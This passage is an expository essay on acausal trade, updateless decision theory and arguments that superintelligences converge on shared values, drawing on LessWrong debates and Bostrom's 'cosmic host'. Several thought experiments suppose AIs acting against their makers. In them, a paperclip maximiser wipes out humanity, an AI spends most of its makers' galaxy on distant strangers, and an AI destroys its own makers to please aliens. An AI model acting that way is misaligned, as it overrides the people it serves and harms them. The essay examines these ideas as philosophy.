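Unusual agents have a different problem, which Armstrong described in another LessWrong post. Distant agents know only what kinds of agent are likely to exist. An unusual agent can't tell them it exists, so few will do anything for it, and it has little reason to do anything for them. Armstrong imagines a group of humans who share a goal, one of whom will get control of everything. By coincidence, that person makes decisions quite differently from the rest. Distant agents can't know this, so the person can refuse to trade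 without affecting how those agents treat humanity. A community couldn't exploit this by deliberately choosing an unusual ruler, because distant agents could predict that communities would do so.

Armstrong concluded that there may be no acausal trade at all if all agents are unusual enough and want sufficiently different things. The usual reply is that a vast universe could contain enough agents to overcome these barriers. A vast universe helps agents of a rare but predictable type, because many of them will exist and others can take them into account. It helps much less when nobody elsewhere would think of an agent's goals, since a larger universe doesn't make those goals easier to guess.

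## Adopting a common goal before knowing one's position

Acausal traders with different programs have to estimate how closely their choices are linked. Copies of a single program don't have this problem until they start to observe different things, so cousin_it's very smart agent would adopt a sum of its copies' utilities, weighted by its prior, at startup. As cousin_it told Skalse, this "barely feels like trade at all". The agent only has to decide that its later observations won't change whose interests it serves, with no partner to model or bargain with.

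### Two copies and ten units

Suppose an agent is about to copy itself, and the two copies will compete for 10 units of a resource. Each copy will care only about its own units. A fight would waste 4 units and leave each copy with 3.

If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be either copy, a fight is worth 3 to it and an even split is worth 5. It therefore does better by committing both copies to a shared goal before they can tell which is which. If utility is linear, equal weights don't require an even split, because giving everything to one copy is also worth 5 on average. The even split is strictly best only if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If utility is the square root of the number of units, for example, an even split is worth about 2.2 and giving everything to one copy about 1.6.

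Now suppose that the agent's prior probability of being the first copy is 0.9, and that utility is linear again. If the first copy gets x units, the weighted sum is

0.9x + 0.1(10 − x) = 1 + 0.8x,

which is highest when x is 10. The agent commits to giving the first copy everything, and expects 9 units. The second copy gets 0, although it could have got 3 by fighting.

Diminishing returns help the second copy only a little. With square-root utility, it gets about 0.12 units. With logarithmic utility, each copy's share is proportional to its prior, so the second copy gets 1 unit, and it would do at least as well as in a fight only if the prior of being the first copy were 0.7 or lower.

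An updateless second copy accepts this even after it learns which copy it is. If the copies updated, they would bargain like ordinary selfish agents and, with 3 each as the fallback, would get 5 each under Nash's rule. Judged by the prior, being updateless raises the agent's expected payoff from 5 to 9, though the second copy bears the whole loss. With equal odds and linear utility, the agent would gain nothing over a successful bargain, except that nobody would have to enforce the deal.

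A lot therefore depends on the prior, and it is not obvious where a figure like 0.9 would come from. It is the probability the agent assigns to being a particular copy, not the chance that the copy gets made, since both copies will exist. Philosophers disagree about how to set such probabilities. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) avoids the question of which copy you are by treating it as having no answer until you find out, and says that until then "You're all your copies at once."

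Copies that have already seen different things also need to choose a whole policy together. LessWrong's page on updateless decision theory gives the example of an agent that sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20. It gets nothing if a simulation of it that sees the other result chooses differently. Under an early version of the theory, the agent picked each act separately and could settle on $10, because it might expect the simulation to choose $10. Under a later version, it picks the best complete plan, which is to take $20 whatever the coin shows.

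### When selfish agents want to change

A selfish agent often has a reason to become less selfish before it makes copies of itself. In a reply to Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), a commenter imagined that one of an agent's two future copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, an agent with equal chances of being either copy prefers the 2 units, which are worth 1 to it on average, to the 1 unit, which is worth 0.5. But if the copy that chooses is selfish, it will take the 1 unit. The agent would therefore like to change before it is copied, so that the copy chooses the 2 units.

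Dai distinguished three designs for a selfish agent. The first values its own perceptions. The second has a fixed utility function that includes a detailed description of the individual it cares about. The third starts by caring about everyone, and after each observation stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Only the second has no reason to change itself.

If the third kind of agent rewrites itself before it observes anything, it keeps caring about all its copies. If it waits until it knows that it is the second copy, it best serves its current values by making its concern for the second copy permanent. So self-modification can prevent a conflict between copies or lock one in, depending on when it happens. Dai pointed out that a human might instead decide that changing values in response to observations was a mistake, and go back to earlier values. A human who returned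 to the values held before the first observation would no longer be selfish.

### Honouring a policy that now costs you

The second copy is in much the same position as someone who has lost the coin toss in counterfactual mugging and must decide whether to pay the predictor $100, although they can no longer win the $10,000 prize. In the original version, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the person hears about the game only after the toss. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, and anyone who knew about the game in advance could secure that value by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused to pay. Nesov asked whether a person who never had the chance to sign should pay anyway.

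A commenter tried to make the case more familiar. Two lottery tickets are left at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Another commenter thought that you clearly owe Bob $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But the debt may instead seem obvious because you have a long friendship with Bob and want him to do you such favours again, whereas Nesov's predictor will never come back.

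Another objection was that an equally strange being might reward the opposite policy. Suppose an "anti-mugger" gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the mugger. If p is the chance that you will meet the anti-mugger instead of the mugger, a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below about a third. The best policy therefore depends on how likely the agent thought each situation was before it found itself in one, but this doesn't refute the updateless approach.

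*Disentangling four motivations* (2023) examines why an agent that was not built to be updateless might still act as if it were:

- It may have committed itself earlier, when paying still looked profitable.
- It may care about what happens in the world where the coin landed the other way.
- It may suspect that it is in the predictor's simulation, in which case paying could earn the real agent $10,000.
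- It may reject every theory that updates because of other problems with those theories.

These reasons don't all apply in the same cases. An agent that relies on an earlier commitment has no reason to pay if it was "born into" the problem and never had a chance to commit beforehand. The second copy in the example doesn't care about the first copy's units and isn't in a simulation. So unless it objects to updating in general, its only reason to accept getting nothing is that it committed to doing so before the copying.

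### The veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. cousin_it's agent also chooses before it knows which position is its own, but it has a probability for each one. Rawls's choosers don't know the odds, and he thought they should first consider how the worst-off would fare. This rule gives each copy 5 units whatever the prior. Harsanyi had the chooser assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility, which amounts to maximising average utility. The agent with a prior of 0.9 partly knows its position, so it sets terms that favour the copy it expects to be.

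Rawls also thought that people should not agree to terms they might be unable to keep if things turned out badly for them. An updateless agent by definition keeps any terms it agrees to, but an agent unsure whether it will stay updateless has reason to share his concern.

Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) tries to stop an updateless agent from completely neglecting one possibility. In its main example, an agent thinks its makers are equally likely to want puppies or rainbows, and will soon find out which. There are two possible worlds, one for each answer. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if the makers want rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if they want puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Suppose that whichever they want, they want it in both possible worlds, including the one that isn't real. Then always making rainbows is worth 100 on average, always making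 puppies is worth 90, and giving the makers what they turn out to want is worth 95. So the updateless agent makes rainbows even after it learns that they want puppies.

Demski's remedy treats the possibilities as parties to a bargain. The fallback is what an agent that updates would do, and the agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that fallback, as in Nash's rule. If the fallback is the fight, each copy gets 5 units. A variant accounts for the prior by raising each gain to the power of that party's probability. If the first copy has a prior of 0.9, it gets 6.6 units and the second gets 3.4, so both do better than they would by fighting.

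Under the agent's own prior, this bargain is worth only 6.28, compared with 9 for giving the first copy everything. A critic of the puppy example similarly objected that if it doesn't matter which world is real, the agent should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. The reply was that the makers do want one or the other, and are better off if the agent finds out which. That reply works less well for the case of the selfish copies, because the agent before copying has no hidden true preference to discover and just expects to be the first copy.

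The milder terms have a practical advantage, however, because the second copy will accept 3.4 units even if it has stopped being updateless, since a fight would get it only 3. If the second copy accepts getting nothing with probability q and otherwise starts a fight, the harsh policy is worth 9q + 3(1 − q), which is more than 6.28 only if q is above about 55%.

### Deals made before anyone exists

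Stuart Armstrong considered how far the same idea extends to agents with different source code. In a LessWrong post, he imagined "waiting souls", one for each utility function, that negotiate before the universe begins and before anyone knows which agents will exist. He identified this with Rawls's veil of ignorance. Every agent that later exists would maximise the single joint function the souls agreed on. Armstrong called such agreements pre-existence deals.

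He considered giving every utility function equal weight. This is simple, but an agent with a one-in-a-billion chance of existing would count as much as one that is certain to exist. If that chance fell to zero, the agent would count for nothing and the outcome would change abruptly. He therefore preferred to weight each utility function by the probability that its agent would exist.

Suppose the universe will only ever contain Clippy or Stapley, and a coin toss decides which. Whichever exists can make 10 units of its own product or 15 of the other's. Before the toss, each expects 5 units of what it wants if there is no deal, and 7.5 if they agree to make each other's product. But if Clippy is the one that exists, the deal requires it to give up 10 paperclips to make 15 staples in a universe where nobody wants them.

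Weighting by probability doesn't guarantee that every soul gains. If Clippy has a 90% chance of existing, paperclips get a weight of 0.9, and even Stapley has to make them. The staple soul then expects no staples, but it would have expected 1 without a deal. The same thing happened to the second copy, except that here Stapley would be serving an agent that doesn't exist.

Armstrong also described souls whose goals count only in worlds where their owners exist. Clippy then owes Stapley nothing if they can never coexist, and the deal becomes much more like ordinary acausal trade. Other agents would join only if they saw an actual gain, given who else was likely to take part.

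### Insurance that arrives too late

Armstrong doubted that an existing agent had any reason to honour a deal it would have made before it existed. In a 2017 post on LessWrong, he imagined a predictor telling you that you had a 50% chance of being born with radically different values, which you consider stupid. He thought this gave you no reason to serve those values. A causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem can profit by changing itself beforehand, but nobody can change themselves before they exist, and once you exist, you can only lose by joining the deal.

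He allowed some exceptions. If someone had simulated both possible people before either existed, the simulations could have made a deal, and you might go along with it if you weren't sure whether you were a simulation. A large network of agents could also enforce the deal by punishing those who refused. You also have a reason to trade if the worlds where the others exist are real and you care about what happens in them, but that is ordinary acausal trade.

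Armstrong's argument is strongest against an agent that needs a profit motive to become updateless. An agent built to be updateless would honour the deal without that motive. Armstrong replied that humans are not ideal agents of this kind and don't have to build any.

Even willing agents would need to agree on a prior. Suppose that Clippy's prior gives paperclip maximisers a 70% chance of existing, while Stapley's gives staple maximisers a 70% chance. Under Clippy's prior, making 10 paperclips is worth 7 and making 15 staples is worth 4.5, so Clippy maximises the joint function by making paperclips. Stapley makes staples for the same reason, and the deal achieves nothing. Clippy's own existence may be evidence that paperclip maximisers are common, but Clippy can't use that evidence under the deal. Treutlein avoids this problem by assuming a common prior, and lists relaxing the assumption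 as important future work.

Armstrong also asked how much effort agents must make to avoid dealing with logically impossible ones. In a variant of counterfactual mugging, the predictor bets on whether 17 × 19 is 323 instead of tossing a coin. You may not know the answer at first, but Armstrong thought you should work it out before committing yourself. You would then exclude from the deal any agent that could exist only if 17 × 19 were something else.

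When the calculation is harder, it is less clear which agents to exclude. A commenter on *Disentangling four motivations* imagined three agents. One knows that the hundredth digit of pi is odd, one has "learned" that it is even, and one hasn't worked it out. At least one of the first two is impossible, but the ignorant agent can't tell which and has reason to take both into account. If the agent that knows the truth wants to cooperate with the ignorant one, it may indirectly have to consider the impossible agent too, even if it refuses to deal with impossible agents itself.

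### Agents that cannot change in time

Chris van Merwijk raised more practical doubts about cousin_it's proposal. An agent that can't change its code before it observes the world might, for example, have to reprogram itself with an external device. By the time it found the device, it might know which copy it was. If it was the second copy in the example, it would no longer want to give the first copy everything. An agent that was already updateless wouldn't need the device, since it could follow the best policy without it. The objection therefore applies to agents that have to become updateless, as Skalse's original example suggests they do.

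An agent might also not know that it has copies. It could partly deal with this by adopting a conditional policy, such as sharing with any copy it meets, and would lose very little if it never met one. But it would have to think of the possibility before meeting the copy, and assign a probability to being each of the two copies.

His third objection, that a new utility function might require a new architecture, matters less for an agent whose goal is stated separately and can be edited. Van Merwijk thought it unwise to assume that future AGIs would be the right kind of agent, and expected that most would not be.

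cousin_it's reply, that the proposal was mostly about idealised agents, answers all three objections by assuming that the agent has the necessary abilities from the start. It does not show that intelligence alone would give an agent those abilities, or that it would acquire them before its first important observation.

An agent that adopts the shared goal before knowing its position must also keep that goal afterwards. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents preserve their properties over time. Earlier work on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard ran into serious obstacles from Löb's theorem. Demski and colleagues instead sketch basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several updateless versions.

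### Trade between different programs

According to cousin_it, nobody could yet formalise acausal trade between different programs. Such trade differs most clearly from the agreement between copies when an agent asks what would happen if it chose differently. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that the agent should imagine a different output from its decision algorithm, wherever that algorithm runs. If two copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma, imagining that one cooperates means imagining that both do. If the other player runs a different program, the agent needs to know what its own choice logically implies about the other player's. The paper describes two partial attempts to formalise updateless decision theory and concludes that nobody had a fully satisfactory account of such implications.

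However, researchers had already formalised some cooperation between different programs. According to *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023), Slepnev showed in 2010, four years before the paper by Barasz and colleagues, that programs that work like FairBot cooperate even if their source code differs. cousin_it's remark therefore makes most sense as a claim about trade between agents that can't read each other's code, such as distant ones.

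Since 2018, Cooper et al. and Duclaux et al. have extended the results for programs that can inspect each other. Duclaux et al. also developed a model in which a program doesn't see its opponent's code and receives only the probability of each program its opponent might be running. For example, its only information might be that the opponent belongs to the same family of AI models.

In this model, the probabilities still have to depend on the program the opponent actually runs. If the probabilities are the same whatever program that is, the players face the original game, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they both defect. Distant agents seem close to this extreme. Clippy's beliefs about Stapley come from general knowledge, and they would be the same if Stapley ran a program that never made paperclips.

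Treutlein's model covers agents that have no contact, but it takes the correlations between their choices as given. Nobody has yet found a general method for calculating these correlations for two different programs that can't inspect each other.

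## The argument that very intelligent agents with different preferences are rare

Skalse's conclusion requires almost all very intelligent agents, including many that will never meet, to end up pursuing the same thing. This is a much stronger requirement than one successful trade between two strangers. By July 2018, other people had reached Skalse's conclusion at least three times.

### Three earlier versions

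The first version grew out of a puzzle about probability. Dai (2009), in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, asked how agents should reason when they don't know where or when in the world they are. (*Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates the post to 7 June 2009.) Vladimir Nesov, who proposed counterfactual mugging, commented that possible worlds can trade with each other. Dai thought this had "fairly radical implications" and traced them in three steps:

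1. Two agents in the same world know each other's source code. If each adopts a common set of preferences, they are in effect cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.
2. An agent identifies another agent in a different possible world, which has also identified it. Each adopts a common set of preferences because it expects the other to do so.
3. By repeating this step, or by making a single global trade, all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents arrive at one set of preferences.

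Dai put this as a question, and noted that agents with the resulting preferences might not be maximising expected utility. Nesov thought the conclusion followed. For example, a paperclip maximiser might wipe out humanity and later notice that humans had a real chance of building an AI that shared their values. It would then set aside some resources to restore humanity, as its part of a trade with the AI that humans might have built.

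A critic was suspicious of this, arguing that there are so many possible preferences, and human values are so complicated, that a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to single out human values. Nesov replied that the weight of human values would depend on how likely humans had been to succeed. The critic then asked why the AI shouldn't calculate that chance from a time before humans had evolved, when it was tiny. Nesov thought the AI would care only about agents willing to help it in return, and that a shared recent history would make those agents easier to identify.

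In 2012, the LessWrong user jsalvatier posted a version of the argument that had come up at a Seattle meetup. In this version, the universe is very large, and many civilisations that will never meet build AIs that follow something like updateless decision theory. The AIs start with very different goals because their makers evolved differently. Each AI estimates which goals the others have and trades with them acausally. Since it expects many partners, it bargains away most of its influence over its own surroundings. Its original goal then has little effect on what it does, and all the AIs act as if they had one combined utility function. jsalvatier found this conclusion surprising and asked what was wrong with the argument.

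Alexander published the boldest version on April Fools' Day 2018, noting that the date lets anyone speculating about God claim to be joking. *The Hour I First Believed* supposes that every logically consistent universe exists and a superintelligence eventually takes control of each. These superintelligences can't affect one another, but they can work out what the simpler universes contain. One that wants to protect sentient beings might turn an uninhabited star into paperclips in exchange for a paperclip maximiser elsewhere sparing a young civilisation.

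Alexander thought that a values handshake, in which each superintelligence that joined would replace its values with an average of the members' values, would be more efficient than many separate trades. Every sane superintelligence would join because it would do better than by staying out, and together they would amount to a single mind. They might also give weak members extra weight, because any of them could have been weak. They would then maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join, which a utilitarian would regard as the moral law.

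Issawiki's page on *The Hour I First Believed* says it is plausible that most superintelligences will follow something like a universal law, but predicts that this law will look mostly alien to humans. If most civilisations fail to give their AIs the goals they intended, the average of the AIs' goals will reflect those failures.

### The argument step by step

These versions and Skalse's rely on roughly the same six premises:

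1. Each agent does better by its own goals if it cooperates than if it doesn't, even after paying to enforce the deal.
2. Very intelligent agents accept deals with agents they cannot contact.
3. They can estimate what those agents want well enough to serve them.
4. A single utility function shared by everyone is better for each agent than narrower deals.
5. The agents all reach the same weights without discussing them.
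6. An agent that adopts the shared utility function no longer has its original preferences.

Skalse called differences unlikely rather than impossible, so the premises need to hold only for most very intelligent agents. But if each premise held for 80% of the agents that satisfied all the earlier ones, only about 26% of agents would end up with the shared utility function.

### Whether a universal deal pays

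Suppose a million AIs with different goals control one galaxy each. If every AI divides its galaxy equally among all the goals, each goal gets a millionth of each galaxy, or one galaxy in total. An AI that cares only about the total resources spent on its goal gains nothing, because it already had one galaxy to spend.

The deal does benefit the AIs if different galaxies suit different goals, or if resources spent on a goal have diminishing returns within each galaxy. For example, suppose an AI's utility is the sum, over all galaxies, of the square root of the resources spent on its goal in each. Without the deal, it spends one galaxy's resources on its goal and gets a utility of 1. Under the deal, its goal gets a millionth of the resources in each of a million galaxies, so its utility is a million times the square root of a millionth, which is 1,000.

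An AI that cares only about its own galaxy would lose almost everything. One participant in the 2012 thread similarly called it a poor trade to give up local influence for a small amount of control over a global utility function. The AIs would do better to trade away influence over distant places, which matter more to the agents who live there. In this view, a human-built AI would agree not to stop the Babyeaters, aliens in a story by Yudkowsky, from eating their babies. In return, other aliens would agree not to force humans to live without pain.

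This treaty makes sense for agents that might one day reach each other. If they never can, they have no influence over distant places to give up and can trade only their local influence. The proposal then amounts to each agent pursuing its own goals locally, as it would without a deal.

When asked why a universal deal would be so bad, the same participant imagined an alien race whose values are the exact opposite of ours. Our AI wipes us out to please the aliens, and theirs wipes them out to please us. But agents would accept that exchange only if they cared more about destroying the other side than about surviving. If each side values its own survival at 10 and the other's destruction at 4, mutual survival is worth 10 to each and mutual destruction only 4. Another participant raised a more ordinary worry that is harder to answer, suggesting that humans may care especially about the people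 who exist now, and that an AI built to serve them might refuse to give up much of humanity's future for resources far away.

### Agents that never accept acausal deals

An AI can improve itself many times without coming to accept acausal deals. Issawiki's page on *The Hour I First Believed* cites Yudkowsky's idea that AIs with different starting points can end up in entirely different places after many rounds of self-modification. An AI that starts with causal decision theory would turn itself into what the page calls "son-of-CDT", not an updateless agent.

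Such an AI has reason to change itself only for the sake of predictors that will examine it later. Agents in other universes will never examine it, so it sees no benefit in becoming the kind of agent that helps them.

If such an AI controlled a universe, agents elsewhere could gain nothing from it by being generous, so they would have no reason to give its goals any weight. Armstrong added that people might deliberately build AIs that refuse to trade acausally. The 2012 thread suggests a motive, since an AI's makers might be appalled to see it spend most of their galaxy on strangers.

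Very intelligent agents may not all discover the correct decision theory, because an agent judges a proposed change to its decision theory by the theory it has now. Nobody has settled which theory is correct, so we also can't assume that it recommends such deals. One participant in a discussion of the forum post *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* cautioned that without a formal solution to decision theory, we can't be very sure acausal trade is possible. Dai has also become more cautious, recalling in a comment on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that updateless decision theory had looked more like a clear advance in its early days, when it seemed to solve several problems at once.

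Competition wouldn't remove the agents that refuse, either. Miller and colleagues describe extreme competition in which an agent that adapts too little dies, but an agent that controls its own universe has no rivals there. Agents elsewhere can't take its resources, however much they gain from trading with one another, so it can go without those gains forever.

### Guessing what distant agents want

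jsalvatier suggested that AIs would estimate each other's goals. A critic objected that this required either a universal system of goals or signals faster than light. jsalvatier meant only that an AI could estimate which kinds of planets exist, how life would evolve on them, and which civilisations would result.

The critic wondered whether evolution was predictable enough. In Fisherian runaway, a preference for some trait in mates and the trait itself can reinforce each other until the trait becomes extreme (the usual example is the peacock's tail). If goals can develop like this, an alien civilisation could want almost anything. The critic soon doubted this argument, because some goals, such as immediate self-destruction, presumably can't arise this way. But an AI would still have to find clusters of similar goals that were specific enough to act on and common enough to matter next to the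 goals of its own makers, for which it has direct evidence.

In reply, a participant argued that rare goals could matter if enough agents might have them. Suppose a goal has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising anywhere, but a million AIs will have it if it does. The expected number of such AIs is 1,000. The participant thought this was the same as being certain that 1,000 of them exist, which would be enough to dilute the preferences of any one AI.

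For an AI that cares only about expected totals, the two cases are equivalent. Its gifts would be useless 999 times in 1,000, but the remaining time there would be a million AIs to return them. An AI that dislikes risk would treat the cases differently. The critic also complained that the numbers were "straight out of the air", and that one could just as well invent a goal that arises nine times in ten.

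A large expected number of AIs with other goals is also not enough for an AI to work out what to do. Suppose it can think of a billion goals as likely as this one, each with 1,000 expected AIs. It then expects a trillion AIs, so its own goal gets very little weight, but no other goal gets more than a billionth of the weight. If the goals have little in common, the AI knows that it should serve others but has almost no idea how. The critic compared this to how people care a great deal about how to govern, the moral status of unborn children and who should have sex with whom, but don't agree about any of it.

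In another LessWrong discussion, somebody worried about the vast number of potential partners. A commenter replied that we handle uncertainty about the future by making decisions "in bulk". People who save money don't have to predict exactly how they will spend it, and an AI might likewise help whole classes of agents without identifying any of them. It might also learn about them from simulations. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* argues that any detailed simulation of a civilisation, even one made for entertainment, contains valuable information about who ends up with power, what they want and whether they would trade.

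These methods help only if the AI's picture of other worlds is accurate. A sceptic suggested testing the idea on all the programs in a very simple programming language, rather than on programs chosen because they trade. Real trading networks might turn out to be very rare, and vastly outnumbered by programs that mistakenly "trade" with partners that don't exist. Nobody in the discussions covered here reported running such a test.

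### One deal or many

Even if acausal trade is common, agents may form several groups. Issawiki's page on *The Hour I First Believed* points out that two superintelligences might do a values handshake only with each other. Each group would share a utility function, but agents in different groups would still want different things.

Nesov had recognised in 2009 that a global deal would have to be better for its members than any deal some of them could make among themselves. Dai compared this with the core, a concept from cooperative game theory. An outcome is in the core if no player or group of players can do better by acting on their own. In Treutlein's model, an outcome in the core can still leave an agent worse off than it would be without cooperation, and that agent would have no reason to join.

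A practical argument for one large deal, however, is that working out a separate bargain for each pair of agents would take an enormous amount of reasoning, since a million agents form about 500 billion pairs. Andrew Critch argued in 2023 that a civilisation should instead estimate what its potential partners value overall and produce that, so that many of them reward it at once. This is a good reason to prefer a few broad deals to many narrow ones. But no single deal has to include everybody, since an agent could save most of the effort by dealing only with the agents it finds easiest to predict.

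Everyone in a group also has to choose the same weights. In 2009, Dai asked whether this would require a rule so fair or obvious that agents could agree on it without discussion. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, lists several ways in which advanced civilisations might share influence, including one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of available energy. These rules can give very different results. If one civilisation has a trillion people and 1% of the energy, and another has a billion people and the other 99%, the first gets about 99.9% of the votes under the first rule, half under the second and 1% under the third.

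| Rule | First civilisation's share | Second civilisation's share |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| One civilisation, one vote | 50% | 50% |
| One joule, one vote | 1% | 99% |

Alexander hoped that agents could settle the matter by imagining that they didn't know how powerful they would be. Issawiki's page on *The Hour I First Believed* objects that they would first have to agree on what they are supposed not to know. If everyone counts equally, civilisations can gain influence by breeding. If only the superintelligence in each universe counts, some superintelligences may never have had a chance of becoming powerful, perhaps because their goals were too complicated, and it is unclear whether these should count as much as the others.

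Oesterheld noted that agents with slightly different weights could still get some of the gains from trade. But they would not have the same utility function, so rough agreement on the weights supports a weaker conclusion than Skalse's.

### Keeping a deal without changing one's goals

Somebody in the 2012 thread asked jsalvatier whether ordinary trade also leaves everyone with the same utility function. In one sense it does, because according to the Coase theorem in economics, people who bargain perfectly act as if they were maximising a single measure of welfare, in which each person's weight depends on their wealth and bargaining power. But a baker who sells bread to a vegetarian doesn't become a vegetarian, because people trade to get more of what they already want.

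Nesov thought that even a global deal wouldn't require agents to change their preferences, and that merging was "just a way of looking at the system". One can describe three cooperating agents as three agents, as one agent cooperating with a merged pair, or as a single merged agent, and each description fits the same behaviour. When a commenter later asked whether "cooperation" was a misleading word for such a system, Nesov agreed that it would be better to speak of an interaction "wherein the agents work on their own goals".

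A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* likewise describes acausal trade as a way to extend coordination, in which things in different places carry out their parts of a shared policy. It adds that the coordination that already exists within one agent doesn't explain how agents that had never considered each other could establish such a policy.

Alexander's superintelligences reprogram themselves, but agents in different universes can't observe this and can only predict what each other will do. If Stapley predicts that Clippy will make staples because doing so leads to more paperclips elsewhere, Clippy doesn't also have to start liking staples. Clippy might still change its goals if it feared that it would later go back on the deal.

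The two possibilities can lead to different behaviour. Suppose that Clippy is making staples under a deal and then learns that no staple maximisers exist anywhere. If it still wants only paperclips and acts on what it learns, it will stop. If it has come to value staples for themselves, it will carry on. (An updateless Clippy might carry on in either case, if its original policy required this.)

Skalse defines optimising a utility function only by how an agent affects its surroundings, which makes the last premise much easier to satisfy. By this definition, Clippy optimises the shared utility function if it reliably acts as that function requires, whatever its motive. But agents can then "have the same utility function" in the way that traders in a perfect market do, which is a much less surprising claim than that they want the same things.

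### Three different conclusions

People who say that very intelligent agents will have the same preferences could mean at least three things.

| What is alike | What this means | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | The agents wanted the same things before any deal | Some common cause, since none of the six premises provides one |
| Operative preferences | The agents now pursue the same things for their own sake | All six premises |
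| Behaviour | The agents act as one shared utility function requires, whatever they want | The first five premises |

A deal between agents cannot explain why their original preferences are alike, because the deal depends on those preferences being different. Clippy gains by making staples only because another agent wants staples and can make paperclips. The more successful the argument is, the more varied the original preferences must have been. Those preferences still matter after the deal because they determine what the shared utility function contains.

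Bostrom discusses two ways advanced civilisations might come to cooperate. They might coordinate despite having different preferences, for example by modelling each other's choices, or their preferences might converge as they develop. Some philosophers have held that sufficiently enlightened individuals come to want the same things. Societies with access to AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves might also be drawn toward the same values. Even AIs whose makers fail to give them the intended goals might nearly always end up with similar unintended ones. Bostrom offers these only as possibilities. If preferences did converge in one of these ways, capable agents with different preferences might be rare even if acausal trade never happened.

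Agents that act on the same rule may do different things. In 2009, Nesov described a single global strategy that assigns different moves to agents in different places, depending on what each knows about its situation. Issawiki's page on *The Hour I First Believed* similarly suggests that a universal law would contain many conditional instructions, such as "if your universe has resource of X kind, then take action Y". If Clippy's universe is best for making staples and Stapley's is best for making paperclips, then under their shared utility function each makes what the other originally wanted. A visitor who saw only Clippy's universe would conclude that Clippy loved staples, even though it originally wanted paperclips. A visitor who saw both universes might wrongly conclude from the different products that their rulers had no common goal.

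### Agreement on norms instead of goals

Some recent writers expect distant agents to agree on much less than a utility function. In 2023, Critch proposed that they will settle on norms, an idea he calls acausal normalcy. He considers these norms more important than individual trades, and thinks agents can find them by reasoning about what would be broadly acceptable, without running computationally demanding simulations of each other. He thinks human moral philosophy already involves similar reasoning.

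This sounds circular, since each agent's support for a norm depends on the others' support. Critch answers with Payor's lemma, a result in logic related to Löb's theorem. Suppose a group of agents will all support a norm if they can prove statement S: "If there is a proof that we all support the norm, then we all support it."

1. If the agents had a proof that they all support the norm, they could also prove S, because S follows at once from its second half.
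2. A proof of S would lead them all to support the norm, because they are that kind of agent.
3. So if there is a proof that they all support the norm, then they do. This is S itself, and the first two steps have proved it.
4. Since the agents can prove S, they all support the norm.

The proof removes the circularity, but it works equally well for any norm that the agents are disposed to treat this way, so they can't use it to choose between norms. It also assumes that everyone in the group has this disposition, which an agent built to ignore distant strangers would lack.

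Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, fences and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. A rule against entering someone's home without their consent seems more fundamental than a rule to follow this season's fashions, and Critch thinks civilisations elsewhere would agree. On a cosmic scale, aliens should get our consent in some form before they visit Earth.

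Clippy and Stapley could both accept this norm while Clippy still wanted only paperclips and Stapley only staples. They wouldn't have to weigh the two goals against each other or know exactly what the other wanted. In a story by Scott Alexander, a network of AIs agrees not to interfere with other AIs, including ones that don't exist yet. Armstrong described this agreement as a weaker version of a universal utility function.

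One commenter replying to Critch doubted that acausal trade has any useful high-level order if one considers every possible universe. Another admitted that some of the stronger arguments for such order come from the physics of our own universe. Norms about boundaries may be an example, since they mean little in a world with nothing like separate regions. A third thought, much like Oesterheld, that evidential cooperation leads to a single best compromise morality. Critch says these norms are not so compelling that AI systems would automatically discover and obey them.

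Bostrom calls the most influential powers in existence the "cosmic host". They might include galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the creators of a simulation that we live in, or gods. He thinks that a cosmic host probably exists and may have norms, as clubs and countries do. But its members could also be in conflict or have nothing to do with one another. Even if they are united, they may let each civilisation use part of its resources for its own purposes. Civilisations could then act on different preferences while following a common set of rules.

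Bostrom also suggests that the host may care less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is, which depends partly on how easily its goals can be satisfied. Humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred galaxies. An AI with similar tastes could leave most resources to others and lose little by its own standards, while an AI that valued the hundredth galaxy as much as the first would give up more by doing the same. Agents with very different but modest goals could therefore coexist more easily than agents with similar but unlimited goals.

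*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), a reply to Bostrom, points out that the idea depends on several assumptions. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense, coordinate on a large scale and have stable preferences about the cosmos. At least some of those preferences must also give us a reason to follow them, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. The reply also distinguishes norms from domination. A rule that one side can impose with negligible effort is not a norm just because the weaker side obeys it.

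According to the reply, norms based on mutual prediction are the most speculative kind, because very different civilisations may follow different decision theories, which would make their choices only weakly correlated. Even civilisations that can communicate might wait thousands of years for an answer, which favours simple rules that stay the same for a long time. The more the civilisations differ, the fewer rules can apply to all of them. Some may not take part, either because they hide, expecting contact to lead to war, or because they shut down most of their computers for billions of years until the universe is colder and computation more efficient.

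The same work includes early tests of whether current language models can be steered toward a cosmic point of view. Different families of models tended toward different positions, and written principles did not easily shift the models away from their focus on human interests. The follow-up, *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, warns that the samples were small and that the models may have been matching patterns in text rather than reasoning. The results therefore reveal little about what superintelligent agents would want, but they show no sign that today's models are already converging on the same values.
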